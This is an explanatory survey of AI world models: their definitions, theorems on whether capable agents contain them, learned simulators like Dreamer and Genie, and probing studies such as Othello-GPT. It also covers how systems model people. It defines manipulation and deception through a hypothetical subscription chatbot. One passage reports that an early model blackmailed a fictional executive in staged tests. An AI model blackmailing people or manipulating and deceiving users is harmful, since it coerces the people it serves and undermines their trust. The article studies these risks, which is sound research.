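# World models in advanced AI: how systems learn to model environments, people and institutions, and what this means for safety

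## What a world model is, and why a model of people matters

A world model is an internal model that lets a system predict how its surroundings will change, especially in response to its own actions. A driver who knows that her car will skid if she brakes hard on ice has one. In artificial intelligence, the term mostly refers to models that a neural network learns from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. An AI system's surroundings often include people. A system that can predict what a person will believe, feel or do next is better able to help that person, and also to persuade or mislead them.

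Researchers do not agree on what "world model" means. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) says the term's many usages obscure as much as they clarify. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) lists video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together among the things called world models. A strict definition helps because much of the disagreement about what AI systems "know" comes from people using the same word for different things.

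### Predicting the next state

The strict definition comes from control theory and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. Call the condition of the surroundings at one moment the state, and what the system does next the action. A world model then supplies

P(next state | state, action),

the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. *WoW* (2025), a work on robot learning, writes the same thing as a transition function that takes in a state and an action and returns the state that follows. In practice a system rarely sees the whole state. A camera does not show what is behind the box, so the system has to infer the state from its history of observations, and many learned models predict the next observation, or a compressed code for it, instead of the state itself.

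A state representation encodes how things are now but, unlike a world model, does not predict what follows. *Physical AI* (2026) illustrates the difference with a cup, which has a shape and a position and also spills when someone tilts it. A network that encodes only the cup's position and angle has a state representation, but it needs something more to predict that the table will get wet. As Zhu puts it, a latent representation (a compressed internal code) "alone does not specify how the environment evolves". Accurate prediction does not guarantee a useful representation either. A network that gives every observation the same code can predict its own next code perfectly without having learned anything about its environment.

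The words "given the action" matter just as much. A network trained only to continue videos averages over whatever the people in them did. The same problem arises with human behaviour. Suppose a network learns from old sales records that customers who receive a discount usually stay. If the sales staff offered discounts mainly to customers who already looked likely to stay, the network can predict the records well and still be wrong about how a discount would affect the next customer.

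### From Craik to car racing

The idea of a world model is older than the field of AI. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) proposed that thought works in three steps: it translates outside events into symbols, derives further symbols from them, and translates the result back into events. He compared this to Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like a tide but combines oscillations to reproduce the water level at each moment. An engineer can likewise test a bridge in thought without sending a train over it. Craik wrote that an organism gains this advantage if it carries a "small-scale model" of external reality "and of its own possible actions". Unlike a map, this model includes the organism's actions. He also warned that any such model is an analogy and must fail at some point.

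The modern use in machine learning goes back to Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), though *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls that paper an explicit homage to a design Schmidhuber published in 1990. Ha and Schmidhuber built a three-part system to play a car-racing video game. A vision network compressed each frame into 32 numbers. A memory network took that code, the current action and its running memory, and predicted the next code. A controller with 867 adjustable parameters chose how to steer, accelerate and brake. The vision and memory networks, with about 4.8 million parameters in total, learned from 10,000 runs of random driving, without access to the score.

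When the controller received only the code for the current frame, it averaged 632 points over 100 tracks and wobbled on the corners. When it also received the memory network's internal state, it averaged 906, just above the 900 needed to solve the game. A larger controller without the memory network reached 788, so extra capacity in the controller does not explain the whole gain. Part of the improvement may come from a better picture of the present, because a single frame does not show how fast the car is moving, and the memory network's internal state carries information about the past as well as the future. In a second experiment, on a shooting game, the controller trained entirely inside the learned model and then played the real game successfully.

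### Explicit and implicit models

Ha and Schmidhuber's memory network is an explicit world model, meaning a separate component that its designers trained to predict. Later trained simulators such as Dreamer and Genie are also explicit world models. Designers know where an explicit model is in the system because they put it there.

An implicit world model is predictive knowledge spread through a network that its developers trained for something else. Large language models, which learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, are the main candidates. Zhu explains how they could acquire such knowledge from a record of someone's dealings with the world, written as a sequence of alternating observations and actions. A network that learns to continue the sequence has to predict which action follows the history so far, which amounts to imitating the person. The same training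 objective also requires it to predict which observation follows each action, as a world model does. Zhu adds that plausible continuations do not guarantee accurate predictions when the actions are unfamiliar or the chain of events is long.

Researchers disagree about whether language models have world models. An article in Mint reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, considers training a large language model to be "learning a world model", while the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li calls such systems "wordsmiths in the dark". *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief that Li co-wrote, defines a language model as predicting text and a world model as predicting how an environment responds to action. Settling the question by definition seems too quick, because what a network was trained to output does not determine what it computes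 internally.

Good performance does not prove that a system has a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point out that a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, but few people would say that the table models the game. They therefore look for a world model inside the network. Their definition requires only a state representation, and they leave the effects of actions to future work, so a network can meet the definition without having a world model in the strict sense. Some theorists have tried to prove that a sufficiently capable agent must have a world model.

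### Environments, people and institutions

Most research on world models deals with physical environments such as roads, kitchens and game levels, but the definition does not require a physical environment. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, lists social simulation as an application alongside robotics and driving. According to Mint, Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has argued that many AI systems will have to navigate HR systems and legal documents rather than shops.

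An AI agent that files an expense claim for an employee needs to predict that the web form will reject a file above a certain size, which is a fact about the environment. It does better if it can also predict that a claim above some amount goes to a second approver. That prediction comes from an institutional model, a model of an organisation's rules, roles, procedures and likely decisions. Such a model can also cover the bodies that test and oversee the AI system. The agent does better still if it can predict that this approver sends back any claim without a receipt. That prediction comes from a human model, the part of a world model that predicts what people believe, want, feel, approve of or will do. A user model is a human model of the particular person the system is dealing with, in this case the employee.

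Such models are necessarily selective. Ha and Schmidhuber quote the systems theorist Jay Forrester, who observed that people don't carry a whole government or country in their heads, only selected concepts and the relationships between them.

### Why text and approval reward knowledge of people

A language model can learn about people without being instructed to, because people wrote most of its training text, and what they wrote depended on what they believed and wanted. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrates this with a toy encyclopedia in which each article has one author. Type A authors believe one set of propositions, type B authors believe another, and a third type believes both sets. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles, each ten propositions long, with no labels to identify the author.

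The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, but an article by a type-A author does not include B's beliefs. To predict the next proposition well, the network has to infer the author's type, and it learned to do so. A probe (a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activations to test whether they carry certain information) recovered the type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's internal state to the average for type-A articles, the network produced A's propositions 89% of the time. The task is easy in this toy world because there are only three author types and articles differ in no other way.

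The same result appears less cleanly in real text. In a 2017 experiment that Andreas describes, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews and found a single artificial neuron that tracked whether the writer liked the product. Its activity predicted with 92% accuracy whether the star rating was positive or negative, although the network was never given ratings. Forcing the neuron high or low made the generated reviews favourable or hostile. The general reason, according to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), is that angry and satisfied customers write different messages, so representing a customer's anger helps a system predict the message. Andreas claims only that language models *sometimes* infer *partial* and *approximate* representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions behind a text.

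After the first round of training, developers commonly adjust a language model using people's ratings of its answers, which gives it another incentive to model people. The reward now depends on a person's judgement, so the system has to predict that judgement as part of its environment. What raters approve of overlaps only partly with what is true and useful. If all raters liked the same answers, a model of the average rater would be enough. Modelling the individual user increases the reward further only where people differ and the conversation contains clues about how they differ.

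### What a system might do with a model of someone

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use these to predict behaviour. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) treats it as planning in reverse, inferring goals and beliefs from actions. Participants in its experiment watched a player move through a grid puzzle to collect one of four gems. The paper's computer model simulates many combinations of goals, beliefs and plans, and gives each a probability according to how well it explains the player's moves so far. Planning theory of mind instead uses a causal understanding of another's mind to choose actions that will change it.

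The remaining terms can all apply to a chatbot handling a customer's request to cancel her subscription. If the chatbot estimates from her wording that she is annoyed, it is performing affect inference, which means estimating a person's emotional state from text, voice, face or behaviour. If it then tells her about a cheaper plan and she stays, that is persuasion, which means changing what someone believes or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. If it judges that she is anxious and shows a countdown clock to rush her, that is manipulation, or influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning instead of engaging it. If it regularly tells customers, falsely, that cancelling will erase their files, because customers who hear this tend to stay, that is deception, which means systematically causing false beliefs to achieve some outcome other than the truth.

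The definition of deception does not require the chatbot to want or intend anything, so it can be tested. The boundary between manipulation and ordinary persuasion is harder to draw, because people disagree about when an appeal to emotion stops engaging someone's reasoning. None of the three kinds of influence requires a user model. For example, the false warning about the files works even if the chatbot knows nothing about the reader.

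### Two messages

An example can show how much knowledge of the person could add. An audience has two groups of equal size, and a system can send each person one of two messages. The numbers are the probabilities that a person responds.

| | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Second group | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Message A succeeds with probability 0.8 in the first group and 0.2 in the second, while message B succeeds with probability 0.4 in the first and 0.6 in the second. The groups are the same size, so a system that cannot tell them apart succeeds half the time whichever message it sends. If it knows each person's group, it sends A to the first group and B to the second, and succeeds with probability 0.7. If it guesses each person's group with 75% accuracy, it succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7 in the first group and 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2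 = 0.5 in the second, or 0.6 overall. For any accuracy q of at least 0.5, the overall probability of success is 0.3 + 0.4q.

Information about a person has value here only if it changes which message is best. If everyone responded alike, say with 0.8 to A and 0.4 to B, the system would send A to all of them, and knowing a person's group would add nothing. Knowing the group would also add nothing if the second group's figures were 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B, because A would still be the better message for both groups even though they differ in how responsive they are.

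The example also fits the definition of a world model. The person's group is the state, the message is the action, and the response is the next state. A system that knew everyone's group but lacked the figures in the table would have an excellent state representation but no way to use it.

A system's model of people changes what happens to them only if four conditions hold, any of which can fail. The system must have learned the information, represent it internally, and use that representation to choose its actions, and that use must change the effect on people.

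Learning has failed if the system's guesses about the group are no better than chance. A probe can still succeed in that case, because the information may already be in the input. If a user writes that she is a nurse, finding "nurse" in the activations is little evidence that the network has learned anything. Li and colleagues therefore count a model as learned only if a classifier as simple as the probe cannot read the same information directly from the input.

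A network may also represent information without using it. Li and colleagues imagine a network that holds its world model in one half of its internal state but computes its output only from the other half. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) makes the same point about robots, which can have a three-dimensional model of a scene and not use it. Researchers usually test for this by steering, which means changing a network's internal activations along a chosen direction to see whether its behaviour changes. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) steered the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a staged scenario, an early version of the model blackmailed a fictional executive in 22% of trials, and strengthening its representation of desperation raised the rate. This is good evidence that the representation affects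 action. But when the model wrote its threat, the representation was tracking the desperation of the character the model was playing, not the victim's state of mind, so the experiment does not show that a user model affects behaviour.

Only people can supply evidence for the last link. The obvious experiment is to give the same system information about some randomly chosen recipients but not others, then compare the outcomes. By the usual statistical standards, reliably detecting the rise from 0.5 to 0.6 in the example requires nearly 400 people in each group. Without that comparison, a high success rate shows little about user models, because a system that knows nothing about individual recipients could still persuade 80% of them by sending everyone the same excellent message.

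## Mathematical results on whether capable agents must have world models

An agent can act sensibly without having a model of its surroundings. A robot vacuum cleaner that turns whenever it hits a wall will eventually cover the floor without a map of the room. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that all intelligent behaviour could arise in roughly this way. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, summarise his view as "the world is its own best model". On this view, an agent that keeps observing and reacting does not need to store information it can get by looking.

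If Brooks is right, a system could be very good at dealing with people without having a human model. Several theorems suggest otherwise. They hold for any design, so applying them doesn't require inspecting a system's internals. But they depend on assumptions about the agent and its environment that fit robots and games better than they fit people.

### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that acts to keep an outcome steady, such as a thermostat. Conant and Ashby called a regulator optimal if it made the outcome's entropy, a measure of its unpredictability, as low as possible.

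Conant and Ashby proved a narrower result than their paper's title suggests. Their proof assumes that the regulator knows the exact state of the system, as *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) notes. It also covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex", as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. An optimal regulator can be more complex than necessary if, for example, it chooses at random between two actions that work equally well. The simplest optimal regulators always respond to the same state with the same action, and Conant and Ashby called this fixed mapping from states to actions a model.

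The mapping can also be trivial. Richens and colleagues note that it may assign the same action to every state. If heating is always the right action in a cabin, a heater that is always on would count as a model of the cabin. Even an elaborate mapping from states to actions does not predict what happens next, so it is not a world model in the strict sense. Li and colleagues doubt that the theorem is useful for neural networks, because its premises are "highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings".

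Virgo and colleagues prove a version that covers every good regulator. They say an agent regulates well if there is a set of acceptable combined states of agent and environment that the pair never leaves once inside. An observer can then interpret the agent's internal state x as a belief that the environment is in one of the states that can accompany x within the set. These beliefs stay consistent as the agent acts and receives new input.

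The drawback of this generality is that the model is an interpretation supplied by the observer, and it may be uninformative. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so the belief an observer attributes to it never changes. The interpretation is informative for a detective who rules out one suspect after another, because the detective's beliefs change with the evidence. Since the theorem covers both cases, we cannot use it to determine which of them an AI system resembles.

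### Coping with changed conditions

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, set a stricter requirement, that the agent must keep making good decisions after someone changes the environment. The agent knows what has changed but cannot retrain. Its regret is the expected reward it loses compared with the best possible decision.

The network in the earlier example, which learned from old sales records, could fail this test if the sales staff began offering discounts at random. To keep predicting well after this and every similar change, it must have separated the effect of a discount from the loyalty of the customers who used to receive it.

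Richens and Everitt prove a general version of this for almost all decision tasks of a certain type. If an agent's regret is low under a large enough set of changes, its decisions determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its reward. A causal model specifies which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities. The proof mixes changes in varying proportions and uses the proportions at which the agent's decision flips to calculate these probabilities. The recovered model is exact if regret is zero. If regret is small, the error grows in proportion to it, and the model may omit weak causal links.

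The theorem covers only decisions that do not alter the environment, such as predictions and diagnoses. It therefore does not cover persuasion, such as a chatbot talking a customer out of cancelling, which works by changing what the customer thinks. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, since the restriction mainly simplifies their proofs. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up on this point, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

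### Agents that can pursue many goals

The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues covers actions that change the environment's state. It concerns an agent that can pursue many different goals in one environment with a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities P(next state | state, action). The agent sees the full state, does not choose actions at random, and can get from any state to any other.

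A goal of depth n is a sequence of n sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as a maintenance robot either repairing a machine through a series of steps or finding an engineer and reporting the fault. The failure rate δ is the largest fraction by which the agent's probability of success can fall below that of the best possible agent. If the best strategy achieves a goal with probability 0.8 and δ is 0.25, the agent must achieve it with probability at least 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard for every goal up to depth n.

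An observer who sees only the agent's choices can then calculate an estimate P̂ of any transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1−P)/((n−1)(1−δ))).

In the proof, an observer gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot grips parts from a bin, each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the observer wants to know p. The observer gives the robot a goal with two alternatives, "few" and "many". To achieve "few", the robot must flash a green light and then make five attempts, of which at most k succeed. To achieve "many", it must flash a red light first, and more than k of the five attempts must succeed.

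The robot cannot influence how many attempts succeed, and it has unlimited time to return to the bin between attempts. It can improve its chances only by choosing the more likely alternative, and the colour of the light shows which one it chose. The observer repeats the offer for each value of k. If p is 0.7, the chances are as follows.

| k | "Few": at most k successes | "Many": more than k successes | Better choice |
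|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.998 | many |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.97 | many |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.84 | many |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.53 | many |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.17 | few |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | few |

An optimal robot switches from "many" to "few" at k = 4. Dividing 4 by the five attempts gives an estimate of 0.8, fairly close to the true 0.7. Any p between about 0.69 and 0.87 produces the same choices, so the observer cannot do much better with five attempts, but more attempts narrow the range.

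A less reliable robot makes the switching point less certain. With δ = 0.2, the robot may already choose "few" at k = 3, because 0.47 is more than 80% of 0.53. It still cannot choose "few" at k = 2, because 0.16 is far below 80% of 0.84.

### How accurate the model has to be

Each attempt in the example uses two sub-goals, gripping at the bin and getting the required result. The light adds one more sub-goal to the total, so five attempts make a goal of depth 11 and 50 attempts make a goal of depth 101. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0, the bound on the error is 0.22 at n = 11 and 0.07 at n = 101.

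Greater depth can make up for lower reliability. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent. If it meets this standard at depth 101, the bound is the same as for a perfect agent at depth 11, because (101 − 1) × 0.1 = 11 − 1. An agent that sometimes succeeds at very long tasks must therefore have learned a good deal about its environment.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. For P = 0.01 at n = 101, the bound is 0.014, which is larger than the probability being estimated. In the robot example, if each attempt succeeds with probability 0.01, all 50 attempts fail with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. "Few" is then the better choice even at k = 0, so a robot that thinks success is impossible makes the same choices as one that knows the true figure. Likewise, an agent could do well on all these goals without having learned that one user in a hundred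 reacts badly to a piece of advice.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. Using goals based on up to 50 repetitions, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee any accuracy, but the method still worked. However, the researchers had built an explicit world model into these agents, so the experiment shows that the method can recover an existing model but leaves open whether an agent built without one would acquire it.

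### Agents with only immediate goals

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no world model if all its goals concern the next state. Such an agent only has to know which action is best for each goal. An observer can infer from its choices that one action works at least as well as another, but can't infer any bounds on how likely either is to succeed. If all actions have the same effect, for example, every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

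A system that sends each person one message is in this position. In the earlier two-message example, it would still send A to the first group if the response rates there were 8% and 4% instead of 80% and 40%. A chatbot that only tries to make its next reply pleasing could likewise manage with a list of which replies work best for which users. The theorem begins to apply if the chatbot has to win a user's trust over ten messages to sell her something in the eleventh.

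The result concerns what an agent *must* know, so an agent with only immediate goals may still have a detailed world model, for instance from earlier training.

### Criticism and extensions

The theorem is less surprising than it first appears, because the either-or goals are in effect bets on p. An agent that always takes the better bet must know roughly what p is, so assuming it is competent at these goals comes close to assuming the conclusion. The result is interesting because of the claim that a truly general agent would be competent at them. Richens and colleagues point out that the proof uses only a small set of goals, about as many as the depth n.

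*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that simpler goals are enough. The agent chooses whether to bet on a run of successes or a run of failures. If the robot would rather bet on one successful grip than on two failures in a row, then p, the probability that a grip succeeds, must be at least (1−p)², so p is at least 0.38. Varying the lengths of the runs narrows the estimate.

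*World Models in Pieces* (2026) raises the more practical objection that general agents do not perform equally well on all goals. The original theorem's guarantee no longer holds if the agent always fails at even one class of goals. The paper therefore defines guarantees for one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends on that transition alone. This seems closer to how real systems behave. A customer-service agent might have an accurate model of how people respond to refunds and a poor one of how they respond to bereavement, and we could not judge the second model from the agent's skill with refunds.

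Cifuentes also removes two of the original assumptions. His first extension allows agents that choose at random, provided δ is below 0.5. An agent with δ = 0.5 could flip a coin between "few" and "many" every time and still meet the standard, so its choices would reveal nothing. The bound is also looser. For P = 0.5, δ = 0 and 50 attempts, it is about 0.11, compared with 0.07 for an agent that does not randomise.

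His second extension covers agents that see only part of the state, and it holds even if all states look the same to the agent. The agent needs p only for its opening choice between the alternatives. After that, it can move at random until it has made the required number of attempts, because there is no deadline. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if slow success counted for less than fast success.

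The extension also depends on the goals referring to the true state of the environment, which means the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent might not need to know the true transition probabilities.

### From environments to people

When an agent's success depends on how people respond, as in the two-message example, their responses are part of the environment's transition function. If the agent can reliably achieve many long goals in that environment, an observer can recover a model of how people respond from the agent's policy.

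People do not meet the theorem's conditions, however. The transition probabilities must stay fixed, but a customer who has fallen for a false "last chance" offer will respond differently to the next one. Including her history in the state would address this by making "has never seen this offer" and "has seen it once" different states, but the agent could then never return to the earlier state, because the customer cannot unsee the offer. The proof requires the agent to return to the same state repeatedly, 50 times at depth 101.

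The repair works better for a system that meets many people. If each new customer of a certain kind counts as a return to the same state, the agent can make its 50 attempts on 50 different customers. The recovered probability then describes how often customers of that kind respond. This supports a human model, but supports a user model only to the extent that the state records what distinguishes one individual from another. The repair still assumes that customers do not warn each other.

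The wording of an agent's goals affects whether Cifuentes's result solves the problem that nobody can observe another person's mind directly. A tutor's goal that the student understands fractions is about the student's true state, but in practice developers mostly train systems on things they can record, such as ratings, clicks and purchases. An agent with the goal "the student clicks 'I understand'" needs to predict clicks, and might not have to learn what makes students understand. For systems trained this way, the theorems give more reason to expect models of what people approve of than models of what they believe.

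The theorems also don't imply theory of mind. They concern transitions between states the analyst chooses. If those states describe only messages and replies, the recovered model will predict replies but need not represent anyone's beliefs, desires or emotions. Richens and colleagues suggest that social cognition could grow out of the ability to pursue simple goals, but this is speculation. Their proof concerns a single agent and treats other people as part of its environment, not as agents who model it in return.

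Together, the 2024 and 2025 theorems also show that different abilities require different knowledge of people. Suppose that customers in a good mood also tend to trust the company. To pursue new goals in a stable environment, an agent needs to predict how its messages will change mood and trust. Richens and colleagues show that it does not need to know whether mood causes trust or trust causes mood. It does need to know this to keep performing well when something else, such as a week of bad news, changes people's moods.

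A related result concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out what someone wants from what she does. Richens and colleagues cite a 2016 proof by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh that even perfectly goal-directed behaviour fully reveals a person's goals only if the observer sees it in several different environments. For example, a customer who always picks the cheapest plan may be short of money or may hardly use the service, and a system that only sees her choose between plans cannot determine which.

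### Recoverable, represented and used

Even where the theorem's assumptions hold, "contains a world model" means only that the agent's choices carry enough information for someone else to reconstruct the transition probabilities. Similarly, a box of receipts determines how much a household spent last month, even if nobody has added them up. Richens and colleagues note that they prove the policy encodes a world model, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)".

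Like the lookup table for tic-tac-toe, a huge table listing the right action for every goal and every history would perform perfectly and satisfy the theorem. An observer could recover the probabilities from it, although the table never predicts anything. No real system could store such a table for a large environment, so there is good reason to suspect that capable agents store their knowledge more compactly. But this argument is about memory and training and is not part of the proof.

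An agent's internal activations produce its choices, so they must contain the information in some form. The theorem does not show where the information is, or whether changing it would change what the agent does. Researchers study both questions with probes and steering.

The method can also miss knowledge that an agent has. An agent may predict people well but fail at its goals because it plans badly, and an observer then cannot infer what it knows from its choices. Failure to recover a model of people from a system's behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the system lacks one.

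## Models of the environment: trained simulators and what is found inside networks

Researchers can use the theorems to infer what an agent knows from its choices, but they can also study world models directly. If developers have built an explicit world model, they can compare its predictions with what happens. An implicit model is harder to find, and researchers disagree about what would count as finding one.

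### How a trained simulator works

Most explicit world models follow the pattern of Ha and Schmidhuber's car-racing system, in which one network compresses each observation into a short code, called the latent state, and another predicts the next latent state. Many later systems add a third network that predicts the reward. Developers train these networks on recordings of what a system saw, what it did and how much reward it received, adjusting them so that their predictions better match the recordings.

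A system can use a learned model to plan or to practise. A robot that plans tries out many arm movements in the model, carries out the first step of the best one, then observes what happened and repeats the process. A robot that practises learns from thousands of simulated attempts which movement suits each situation. It can then act without searching through possible movements, as Ha and Schmidhuber's controller did after training inside its model of the shooting game.

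MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, plans with a learned model that only has to predict the reward, the eventual outcome and the move that MuZero's own search would choose. Its latent state therefore does not need to contain enough information to redraw the board. In chess, shogi and Go, MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that had the rules built in, although MuZero had to learn how moves change the game. It also set a record across 57 Atari video games. However, a model this limited may be wrong about anything MuZero rarely does. In *What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (2023), Jinke He and colleagues found that the model predicted poorly how well unfamiliar strategies would do, which limits how much planning can improve on what MuZero already does.

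Dreamer, a series of systems by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, practises mostly in sequences of about 15 steps that its world model generates. According to Parmar's survey of the field, *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (2026), DreamerV3 mastered more than 150 tasks with a single algorithm. One was collecting diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which takes a long chain of preparatory steps, and DreamerV3 did this without human demonstrations. Dreamer 4 (2025) learned from recordings of people playing and then practised only inside its model. It obtained diamonds in the real game, but in fewer than 1% of attempts.

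### Generated worlds

Google DeepMind's Genie models generate video of an environment that a user can move around in. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, reported that the model runs at 24 frames per second and claimed that its worlds stay consistent for a few minutes. Genie 3 has no programmed rules for gravity or collisions. It generates each frame from up to a minute of earlier frames, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*.

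Recordings that include the actions are scarce, but ordinary video is plentiful. According to Tran (2026), in *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models*, Genie 3 infers what happened between frames of unlabelled video and builds its own vocabulary of actions. Tran also reports that DeepMind placed SIMA 2, an agent trained on commercial video games, in Genie 3 worlds it had never seen. The agent could find its way, follow instructions and complete tasks, so the worlds were coherent enough to act in. The experiment did not test whether skills learned there would work in a real kitchen or warehouse. Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds* says that Genie 3 cannot reproduce real places with perfect accuracy.

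Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. It adds sound and characters who move and talk in response to the user. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model that can simulate humans* reports that a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, double the limit of Genie 3. This seems to conflict with the "few minutes" claimed for Genie 3 in 2025. kv.by's *Google представила ИИ-модель Genie 4* notes that Project Genie, the version of Genie 3 that opened to American subscribers in January 2026, limited each session to 60 seconds, which likely explains the discrepancy. If so, the doubling refers to session length and is weak evidence that the underlying model remembers for longer.

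Objects in Genie 4 still change abruptly or vanish, according to TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible*, which also points out that a system can show a ball rolling convincingly down a hill without having learned any physics. Similarly, believable talking characters would show only that Genie 4 generates plausible dialogue, and kv.by reports that their behaviour is not always believable. To count as a model of humans, Genie 4 would have to predict how real people respond.

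The most ambitious demonstration so far combined Genie 4 with the language model Gemini 4 Argon. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* describes Argon breaking robot tasks into steps, which Genie 4 then simulated. One simulation showed a humanoid robot playing draughts. The reports give no success rate for a physical robot.

Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) has been through that test. During training, Meta hid parts of videos and had the network predict a latent code for the missing part instead of generating an image, so the network did not have to use capacity on details such as the exact colour of a ball. After learning from more than a million hours of video, it needed only 62 hours of robot recordings to learn how a robot arm's actions change the scene. The system plans by searching for movements whose predicted latent state is close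 to that of a goal picture. Meta reported success rates of 65% to 80% at picking up and placing unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar rooms. That is impressive for so little robot data, but an arm that fails 20% to 35% of the time is some way from being useful. Tran cites early benchmarks in which this approach needed 1.5 to 6 times less training data than generating images, but it is unclear whether the advantage lasts in larger systems.

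### A board inside a network

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves from 20 million random games of Othello, a game in which players place discs on 64 squares and flip their opponent's discs. The network received only the names of the squares in the order they were played, and it was not told to model the board. After training, only about 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal moves.

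It could not have done this by memorising games. The researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy still made almost no illegal predictions on the excluded games. They also trained probes to read the colour of the disc on each square from the network's activations. The probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time on an untrained network.

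These probes were small neural networks, and simpler linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activations, did badly. The small networks might therefore have been computing part of the board themselves. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg resolved this in 2023 by using linear probes to identify whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. With this change, linear probes read the board almost perfectly. Labelling discs this way makes sense because the network predicts moves for both players and the rules are the same for each.

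In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes on Llama 2, a family of language models. They gave the models the names of tens of thousands of places and trained the probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. The probe on the largest model explained about 91% of the variation in location for places around the world, but less than half for places within New York City. Similar probes predicted when historical figures died and when songs and films came out. The letters in "Lagos" don't reveal where Lagos is, so the models must have learned this from text, perhaps partly because writers often mention neighbouring places together. However, coordinates only represent the state of an environment. A system can't predict from them alone what will happen if someone closes the road between two cities.

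### Why steering is stronger evidence than probing

A probe's accuracy means little without a comparison. Researchers can compare it with the accuracy of the same kind of probe trained directly on the input, on an untrained network's activations, or on random labels. If the probe does just as well with the untrained network or the random labels, it is powerful enough to score well without using anything the network learned.

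Even a well-controlled probing result shows only that the activations and the state are correlated. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out that many different descriptions of the state may be readable from the same activations, and probing does not show which of them the network uses. Steering can help to identify it. In the Othello study, Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output changed to a disc of the opposite colour, then looked at which moves the network predicted. Judged against the legal moves on the altered board, its predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the alteration and 0.12 with it. The method also worked for boards that no legal game can produce, so the network could not have been recalling a similar game.

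Steering also has limits. Suppose a researcher pushes a language model's representation of a town northwards and the model then describes colder weather. The model may be using latitude to predict temperature, or the direction of the push may also encode information about cold. A large push can also move the activations outside their normal range, where the network's behaviour may reveal little about how it usually works. If the output does not change, the network may have a second copy of the information elsewhere. The same problems arise when researchers use these methods to look for what a chatbot has inferred about its user.

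It is also unclear whether Othello-GPT has a world model in the strict sense. It represents the board after every move, but it might work out each board from the full list of moves, without ever predicting how one board turns into the next. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, a 2024 analysis cited by Vafa and colleagues, reports that the network combines many narrow rules that usually produce the right board.

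### Good directions from an incoherent map

A collection of narrow rules can work very well until something unusual happens, as Keyon Vafa and four co-authors showed in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks almost always proposed legal turns and could find valid routes between intersections that were never paired in training.

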